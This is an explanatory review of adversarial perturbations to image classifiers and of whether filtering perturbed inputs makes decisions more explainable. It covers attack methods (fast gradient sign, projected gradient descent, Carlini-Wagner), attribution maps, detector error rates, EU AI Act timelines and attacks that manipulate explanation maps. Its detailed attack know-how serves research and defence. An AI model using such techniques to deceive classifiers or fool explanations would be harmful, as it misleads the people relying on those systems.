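# Whether filtering out adversarially perturbed inputs can make neural network decisions more explainable

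## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what counts as explaining a decision?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A network may label a photograph "panda" but give an altered copy a different label, even though a person sees no difference between the two. Such cases make the network's decisions hard to explain, because no ordinary description of the pictures accounts for the different labels. One proposal is to filter out these inputs with a detector and explain only the decisions on the rest.

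Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on several networks, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The weakness is older than deep learning. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and notes that researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for simple spam filters in 2004. The definition has hardly changed since 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that makes the model give the wrong output.

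### Classifiers, distances and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a grayscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which practitioners read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score, so moving an input across it changes the label.

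An adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is an input x′ that lies within distance ε of x, under a chosen distance measure, but that the network labels differently. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker must produce a wrong label chosen beforehand, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues showed altered photographs of unrelated things, all of which the network labeled "ostrich".

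Most of the literature uses one of two distances. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L-infinity budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.01. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and acknowledge that no such distance measures human perception perfectly. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance but no visible difference. A guarantee that holds within a distance ε therefore only roughly covers the images that look the same to a person.

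### The standard attacks

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses only the direction for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

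x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

A one-step attack is crude but often works. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, such an attack with a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A high score for the chosen label therefore doesn't indicate that an input is clean.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind, moving the input back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. They also used the method for adversarial training, which means training a network on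 adversarial examples with their correct labels. Against the strongest attacks tested, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class, rather than the most damaging change within a size limit. It minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the top score. The attacker can also require the target class to lead by a margin, so that the network makes its mistake with high confidence. When Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on defensive distillation, a defense that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, it succeeded every time.

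All three attacks require access to the network's internals, called white-box access. Attackers without it can estimate the gradient by querying the network repeatedly, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build adversarial examples on their own network and try them on the target, because the examples often transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues observed such transfer even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

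### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

The arithmetic behind these attacks is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". One picture scores +0.6, so the classifier labels it a cat.

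The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the changes to all 10,000 pixels lower it by 1, from +0.6 to −0.4, which changes the classification from cat to dog. A change of just over 0.006 per pixel would have been enough.

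A random change of the same size, in which a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, has much less effect. Each pixel still moves the score by 0.0001, but about half push it up and half push it down, so the changes nearly cancel. The typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, which leaves the score near 0.59 or 0.61. Flipping the label would take a shift sixty times as large, which practically never happens.

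Both changes have an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 1. They differ only in whether the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, changing each of n pixels by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This maximum shift grows with the number of pixels, even when ε stays the same.

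Experiments on real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried random noise as a defense, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel during training. The resulting network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without any defense and 17.9% for a network of the same kind after adversarial training. The common phrase "adversarial noise" is misleading because the perturbation is far from random, though it may look like static to a person.

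Researchers disagree about how much of this arithmetic applies to deep networks, which are not linear. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version, while *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the fast gradient direction crosses many separate linear pieces. The linear example shows how tiny changes can add up, without establishing why trained networks are vulnerable.

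### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by how much it contributed to the decision. The simplest is the gradient of the class score, which shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a known flaw of this method with a network that has one input, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although only x could have raised the output.

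Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of content, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The resulting attributions add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

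*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order. For a linear classifier with independent features, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value.

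LIME explains a network's decision without looking inside the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches, gray out random selections of them and record the network's output each time. They then fit a linear model that uses only a small number of patches to those outputs, and take its weights as the explanation. Versions closer to the original image count more heavily in the fit.

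These methods can disagree. For example, for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number because it is the smaller one. The Shapley calculation splits the credit evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

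### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. This gives the applicant something to contest or act on without describing the model's inner workings.

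Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as one that alters as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves almost the same problem. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) note the similarity and say that the aims differ, since counterfactuals are meant to interpret the model and attacks are meant to deceive it. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, for example because the person concerned may be unable to bring it about. An applicant can try to earn more, but can do little with an explanation that 10,000 pixels should each have been 0.006 lighter or darker.

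### Faithful explanations and satisfying ones

People want an explanation of a model's decision to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached the decision, and plausible, meaning that they find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on systems that process language, warns against treating the two as the same. It gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces explanations for a model's decisions. These explanations may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they have anything to do with what the model did.

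Conversely, an explanation can describe a classifier accurately without justifying its decision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on such words, and therefore that nobody should trust it outside the data it had learned from.

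A strange-looking attribution map therefore has at least two possible causes, a bad method or a strange network. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that told the two apart.

The linear example shows that even a perfectly faithful explanation may be hard to understand. SHAP can account exactly for the fall from +0.6 to −0.4 by correctly attributing −0.0001 to each of the 10,000 pixels. But Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users cannot be expected to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even if they can inspect every weight.

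### Measuring a detector

A detector labels an input as clean or perturbed. It usually computes a suspicion score and flags any input that scores above a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of perturbed inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, so either rate means little without the other.

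The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every possible threshold by plotting the share of perturbed inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

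A detector with a high AUC can still miss most of an attacker's inputs. Suppose a detector perfectly separates 90% of perturbed inputs from clean ones but cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean inputs at all. Its AUC is 0.95. If the threshold allows a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker who learns to produce only the second kind will get past it about 95% of the time. When perturbed inputs are rare, most of the inputs a detector flags may also be clean. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are perturbed, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% will catch 9 of them and flag about 500 clean inputs.

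A measured false-positive rate is also more reliable than a measured false-negative rate. Clean inputs come from ordinary data, so a false-positive rate measured on one representative sample should roughly hold for the next. Attackers choose the perturbed inputs, so the false-negative rate for the attacks that the testers tried may be very different from the rate for another attack.

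## What is the filter proposed to do for explainability?

The proposal is to place a detector before or beside a classifier, withhold the classification of every input the detector flags, and explain only the remaining decisions. If a detector could remove adversarial examples, the people who have to account for the network's decisions would have only cases that are more likely to make sense.

### Where the proposal comes from

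The ideas behind the proposal come mainly from engineers who want to certify machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. Certifying a system means using structured evidence to show that it performs its intended function correctly and safely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes seven main challenges that machine learning raises for certification. The white paper was written by the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French-Canadian research program on dependable and explainable learning. Many of the workgroup's members worked for companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. Explainability and robustness are separate challenges on the paper's list, with a chapter each.

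The explainability chapter discusses detectors for systems that run on their own but can hand control to a human operator. Such a system must detect when a situation is far from its training data, or when it cannot distinguish well enough between the possible answers. It can then switch to a fail-safe module or call the operator, who has very little time to grasp the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system failed to solve and the available actions. The workgroup says the operator doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to may even be counterproductive when a fast reaction is needed.

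The robustness chapter sorts defenses against adversarial examples into those that change the training, those that change how the trained model handles inputs, and those that detect attacks. Some of the detectors treat adversarial examples as out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The workgroup reports that new attacks broke each published defense within a few weeks, and it lists the detection of abnormal or adversarial inputs as an open challenge. The purposes it gives for detecting unfamiliar inputs are to reject them or to raise an alarm.

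Neither chapter proposes filtering as a way to explain decisions. The workgroup uses the word "filtered" in a discussion of risk, where it proposes that an independent safeguard filter out a model's uncertainty when that uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk for the whole system. A system could meet this safety proposal without anyone understanding its decisions.

The white paper's chapter on resilience, the ability of a system to keep operating after a fault, also considers the reverse idea. Engineers might use explanations to monitor a system, and treat any decision for which they can find no explanation as suspicious. The workgroup says this seems hard to do in practice. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes a similar approach, a detector that uses SHAP values from a late layer of the network, based on the hypothesis that adversarial inputs produce anomalous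 explanations.

In an article for the magazine ERCIM News, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, from the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR and the University of Florence, argue that insight into a network's internal representations can help to explain its decisions and estimate its confidence, and that this in turn can help to "trace, characterise, and filter out adversarial attacks". They use explanation to improve filtering, whereas the proposal discussed here uses filtering to improve explanation. But they describe their broader aim as assigning a confidence to each decision by explaining it in terms of the training data, so for them the detector's score is already a kind of explanation.

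The closest idea to "filter, then explain" is a principle that *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) takes from Phillips and colleagues. An explainable system should recognize the limits of the domain it was designed for and give no explanation for inputs outside them. It is less clear whether adversarial examples fall outside those limits. The same survey describes the robustness problem as one of slightly perturbed inputs within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. A photograph of a panda with a few invisible changes is still a photograph of a panda, and an animal classifier should be able to handle it. The principle therefore supports the filter only if such photographs count as out of scope.

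The proposal therefore combines ideas that these engineers mostly keep apart. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mainly studied robustness, the detection of unusual inputs and explainability separately. They called for more work on the connections between them.

### From input to explanation

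Take a hospital with a network that labels scans "tumor" or "no tumor". A scan x arrives. The detector computes a suspicion score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t. If the score is above the threshold, the filter withholds the classification, and the hospital must do something else with the scan, such as repeat it or pass it to a radiologist. If the score is at or below the threshold, the hospital receives the classifier's label f(x). An explanation method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, then produces an explanation of that label. The whole system F works as follows:

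F(x) = f(x) if s(x) ≤ t, and "rejected" if s(x) > t

The detector can run after the classifier. Carrara and colleagues compute their score from activations, the numbers that the network's layers produce on the way to a label, by measuring how far these lie from the activations of training images. The classifier must therefore process a scan before the detector can score it, so even rejected scans have a label, and the filter only withholds it from the user.

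Adding the detector creates a new decision, whether to accept or reject a scan, with its own boundary where s(x) = t. A small change to a scan can now move it across that boundary as well as the one between "tumor" and "no tumor". For accepted scans, F(x) is the same label as f(x), and the network computes it in the same way. The filter changes which explanations people see, but an explanation method applied to f will produce the same attribution map for an accepted scan with or without the filter.

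### Three claims in one proposal

"Filtering makes decisions more explainable" can mean at least three things:

- **Claim A:** decisions on rejected inputs no longer need explaining.
- **Claim B:** "this input is anomalous" is itself the explanation.
- **Claim C:** explanations of accepted inputs become more trustworthy.

Someone could accept any one of these and deny the other two, and they need different evidence.

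Claim A is most plausible when the input is a forgery and nobody has a legitimate interest in the network's answer. If a fraudster doctors a scan to obtain an insurance payment, the insurer needs to know about the tampering, not why the network answered "tumor". But the claim doesn't hold in general, because people often need more than a rejection. A patient whose scan the filter rejects still needs a diagnosis and may reasonably ask why the system refused. The operator whom Delseny and colleagues describe has to know why control has suddenly been transferred. They also expect investigators to look for the root cause of a catastrophic failure and establish how far the fault extends. The rejected inputs may be the part of the record that interests those investigators most.

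So for claim A to hold, the detector must work, and someone must be able to explain its rejections or have a good reason not to. If the detector is itself a neural network, explaining its rejections poses the same problem as explaining the original network's decisions.

Claim B is one answer to that request. "This input is unlike anything in the training data" may be enough to explain the handover, since the operator mainly needs to know not to rely on the system, but it says little about why the network chose its label. Delseny and colleagues hold that an explanation should let a person draw inferences about a system's behavior without running experiments, and that developers and users need to know why a model did or did not assign an input to a class. Calling Szegedy and colleagues' "ostrich" pictures anomalous doesn't explain why the network chose that label over any other.

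Claim B is true only if the flag means what people take it to mean, that someone or something has interfered with the input, and the property that triggered the detector is also the one that changed the label. A detector might instead pick up a harmless side effect of an attack. The version of claim B that Carrara and colleagues suggest has the best prospects, because comparing the input with particular training examples gives a person something to inspect. The comparison still wouldn't explain why the network moved the input away from those examples.

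Claim C concerns the inputs that pass. The filter does not change the decision or explanation for any input it accepts, so it can help only by removing inputs whose explanations would have been misleading. The detector must therefore miss few attacks, and the explanation method must be faithful on the inputs that remain. No detector can ensure that faithfulness, which is also hard to check because, as Tambon and colleagues note, there is no universal measure of whether an explanation has captured the real reasons for a decision.

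The filter would also need to catch small perturbations that change the explanation but not the classification. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses these perturbations. They aren't adversarial examples by the usual definition, since the network still gives the right label, so a detector built to catch misclassified inputs may miss them. The paper proposes making the network smoother, for instance by training it with smoothed activation functions, which changes the classifier and not just the selection of inputs.

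A system's owner can build a model that hides the real basis for its decisions from LIME and SHAP, both of which work by querying a model on altered copies of an input. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) uses anomaly detection to expose this concealment and limit its effect on the explanations. Here anomaly detection makes explanations more trustworthy by protecting an auditor from a deceptive model. The filter instead assumes the model isn't deceptive and is meant to protect it from adversarially perturbed inputs.

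The filter may also interfere with LIME. A photograph with half its patches grayed out looks unlike ordinary photographs, so if LIME has to query the filtered system F instead of the bare classifier f, the detector may reject many of the altered copies. LIME would then lack the outputs it needs to fit its linear model, and whoever runs it would need a way around the filter.

### One million inputs

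Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, including 1,000 that attackers have perturbed. The detector catches 95% of the perturbed inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perturbed | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,900 flagged inputs, only 950 are attacks, or 1.9%. In general, if a share p of all inputs is perturbed, the false-negative rate is m and the false-positive rate is q, then the share of flagged inputs that are attacks is:

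p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)q]

The answer depends heavily on p. On a test set with as many perturbed inputs as clean ones, 95% of the inputs flagged by the same detector would be perturbed. A developer who looked only at that test might conclude that nearly every flagged input has been attacked, and then find a very different proportion in use.

This counts against claim A. Setting the rejected inputs aside leaves 49,950 ordinary inputs without a decision, more than fifty for every attack caught. The people behind those inputs have the same interest in a decision, and in the reasons for it, as everyone else. Humans could review the flagged inputs, but at half a minute each this would take about 424 hours. Tambon and colleagues warn that a detector that rejects too many normal inputs makes a system too passive. The 50 attacks that pass the filter each receive a label and an explanation,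 with nothing to mark them as attacks.

Claim B is weaker. If "anomalous" means that someone has attacked the input, the explanation is false for 98.1% of the inputs that receive it. If it means only that the suspicion score was above the threshold, the explanation is always true but only repeats that the filter rejected the input. A flagged input might also be unusual for innocent reasons. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data that a system receives. Because a flag could result from an attack, a new type of scanner or chance, it is a reason to investigate further but not really an explanation.

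A better detector would help, but for half of its flags to be correct at the same detection rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

The same numbers give more support to claim C. Filtering reduces the share of perturbed inputs from one in 1,000 of those that arrive to about one in 19,000 of those that pass. This affects few explanations, because 99.9% of the inputs were already clean. The reduction also depends on the detector still catching 95% of attacks once attackers know about it. Tambon and colleagues found no theoretical guarantees on how often detectors of unusual inputs miss such inputs, and noted that these detectors can do worse on adversarial examples.

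### What certification and EU law require

In certification, Vidot and colleagues expect the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator to need different kinds of explanation. A filter might help the pilot, who needs a warning, but do little for a designer who wants to know what the network has learned.

The EU's AI Act also separates the two aims that the proposal combines. Its recital 66, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 15*, lists the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include transparency and the provision of information to deployers (the organizations that use a system) alongside robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 15 of the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and requires technical measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, but only "where appropriate".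 The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the solutions should suit the system's risks and context. A filter is thus one possible way to meet the cybersecurity requirement, but installing one does not meet the transparency requirement.

The EU's older data protection law deals with explanation more directly. Delseny and colleagues point out that it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but doesn't specify how complete that information must be. It is far from clear whether "your input was anomalous" would count as meaningful.

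The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws in Annex I. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead require the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation itself, also with a target date of 2 August 2028.

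A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet sets how many attacks a filter may miss or how many clean inputs it may reject.

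## Why is it hard to explain why a small perturbation changed the classification?

Explaining why a small perturbation changed a classification requires naming a difference between two inputs that look alike and showing why it mattered to the network. A radiologist who calls one scan healthy but diagnoses a tumor from a later scan of the same patient can point to a shadow that appears only in the later scan and explain that tumors cast such shadows. With an adversarial example, anyone who has both images can find the exact difference by subtracting one from the other. But the result is a long list of tiny numbers, and nothing in it corresponds to a shadow or anything else that people have a word for.

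### Explaining an input and explaining a change

An explanation of why a network labeled a picture "dog" may not explain why a small perturbation changed the label from "cat" to "dog", because the change involves two inputs rather than one. A long snout may count toward "dog", but if the snout was just as long when the network labeled the picture "cat", it can't explain the change.

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) draws on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded, among other things, that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, pick out a few causes from many, and choose causes the listener can understand. For an adversarial example, the original image and its label provide the contrast, but it is hard to find a few causes that anyone would understand.

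### Ten thousand equal causes

In the earlier example, the linear classifier's score fell from +0.6 ("cat") to −0.4 ("dog") when the attacker moved each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01. Nothing about this classifier is hidden, and each pixel contributed exactly one ten-thousandth of the fall. No single change was necessary, since undoing it would raise the score only to −0.3999, or sufficient, since making it alone would have lowered the score only to 0.5999. Any 6,001 of the changes would have flipped the label. The number of ways to choose them has more than 2,900 digits, and each choice explains the new label equally well.

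The classification changed because every change to a pixel had the sign that lowers the score. This explanation is true and may satisfy an engineer, but it describes how the attacker built the perturbation and applies equally to every picture attacked this way. It doesn't identify anything in this picture that looks more like a dog. No single pixel explains the new classification, just as no single voter explains an election lost by thousands of votes. Analysts can often trace such a loss to a group of voters, such as suburban voters who switched sides, but the changed pixels need not form any such group.

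### What attribution maps show for the two images

For a linear classifier, the gradient map is the list of weights. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that it therefore doesn't depend on the input. The cat picture and its perturbed version have identical maps, even though the classifier labels them differently.

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness gives a map that does depend on the input. For linear models, this map shows the exact contribution of each pixel (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*). A pixel with brightness 0.5 and weight +0.01 contributes 0.005 before the attack and 0.0049 after it, too small a difference to notice on a map. Subtracting the clean image's map from the perturbed image's map leaves −0.0001 at every pixel, just as SHAP does, which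 would print as a plain gray square.

Deep networks allow something similar. Integrated gradients normally compares an image with a black baseline, but it can also compare the perturbed image with the clean one. The attributions then add up exactly to the change in the score, so they map the change rather than either image. In a fast gradient sign attack, every pixel changes by the same amount, so the strength of the map at each pixel depends only on that pixel's average gradient between the two images. Gradient maps tend to be noisy for ordinarily trained networks, as *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. A map of the change is therefore likely to be noisy too.

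Comparing two separate maps is less reliable still, because an attacker can change maps and labels independently. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) considers systems that show people a label together with an explanation. It cites attacks that change only the explanation, only the label, or both. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of the label-only attack, called "full disguise", in which the attacker has also tampered with the network's training data. A pattern planted in the image then changes the label while the map stays roughly the same, so comparing the maps would not show why the label changed.

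### Maps that change while the label stays the same

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that their network classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. For each one, they searched for a small perturbation that kept the label but changed the attribution map as much as possible. They tested the attack on maps produced by plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they tried to shift each map's focus to a cloud above the truck. They succeeded with all three methods, and the network still classified the photograph as a trailer truck.

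Even when each pixel was randomly made 8 brightness steps lighter or darker, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. A person would see less difference than this figure suggests, because the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The deliberate attacks did much more damage. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

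Explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels have the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues tested a method that estimates which training images most influenced a decision, using a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. When they perturbed a picture of a sunflower, the network's confidence that it was a sunflower increased, but the training images listed as most influential changed to pink and red roses.

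Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Their program adjusts an image to bring its map close to a target map, with a penalty for any change in the network's output. They tested this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The label never changed, and the network's output typically moved by only about 0.001. In one demonstration, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on three other network designs.

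A small function shows how this is possible. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A few of these units can compute the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 0.501 and 0.500, the output is 0.501, and the gradient attributes it entirely to the first input. If the inputs become 0.500 and 0.501, the output is still 0.501, but the gradient attributes it entirely to the second. Changing each input by 0.001 has reversed the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the general pattern. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient, so the map can jump at the border between two pieces while the output hardly changes.

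Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for networks with smooth units. Let p and p₀ be two nearby images with the same output, and let h be the gradient map, scaled to length 1. Then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀)

where d is the length of the shortest path between the images along which the output stays constant, and λ is the sharpest curvature in that region. At the kinks of a ReLU network the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed the maps from a copy of the network with rounded-off kinks. This recovered the original maps and was harder to fool even when the attacker aimed at the smoothed version. But the smoothed copy isn't the network that made the decision, so the gain in stability may cost some faithfulness.

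Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability of gradient maps to the network rather than to the methods that produce the maps. A gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one point, and the sensitivity at a nearby point really is different. If so, the maps may be faithful for both images and still do little to explain why the label changed. A map can change a lot while the label stays the same, so when both change, the two changes may be unrelated. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction that changes a map fastest can be at right angles to the direction that changes the class score fastest.

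### What has changed since 2025

More recent work tries to measure how stable the maps are and to separate the method's faults from the network's. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) offer guarantees for individual pixels. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute a map each time, and check whether a given pixel stays among the most important ones or outside them. If it does so consistently enough, they can certify that no perturbation up to an L2 distance of 0.10, a tenth of the distance in the linear example, will change its status in the smoothed map.

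They tested twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers. For maps of the input pixels, plain gradients and integrated gradients had almost no certifiable pixels. The best method was RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output responds. However, a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attacker could change the pixel's status. The test is harsh because its noise is, in total, hundreds of times larger than the perturbations the certificate covers.

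A certificate doesn't prove that a map is informative. When Anani and colleagues took maps from the network's last spatial layer, plain gradients became one of the most stable methods. But these maps showed nearly the same grid-like pattern every time, and when four pictures were arranged in a grid, they were no better than chance at picking out the one that showed the class in question.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests count the network's weaknesses as faults of the explanation method. The network may process two images quite differently even if they look alike to a person, and a good method should then give different maps. They propose comparing maps only between images that receive similar scores from the network for the same class. By an older measure, integrated gradients was the least stable method on a well-trained network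 for small color photographs, but the fourth most stable on a badly trained one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked the same on both networks.

Kiourti and colleagues found that a more stable map can be less faithful to the network, so steadier maps may not solve the problem. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was the second most stable method but the least faithful, judged by how well its scores predicted the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness but don't settle the question.

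Several papers look for a remedy in how the network is trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reviews growing evidence that the quality of a map depends on the model's training as well as on the explanation method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) again links the fragility of gradient maps to curvature and seeks training methods that reduce it. But *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a map can be stable even when the model uses the wrong features.

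### The counterfactual puzzle

Counterfactual explanations look better suited to the task, because they describe changes. But a program that searches for one solves the same problem as many attacks do:

find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is the desired label

A program that searches for a small change to a loan application that would alter a bank classifier's decision may find that a higher income would have secured the loan. The same search applied to a photograph and an image classifier will probably produce an adversarial example. Browne and Swift use the term "explanatory divide" for the puzzle that the same calculation seems to explain the loan decision but makes the image classification more baffling. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for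 generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

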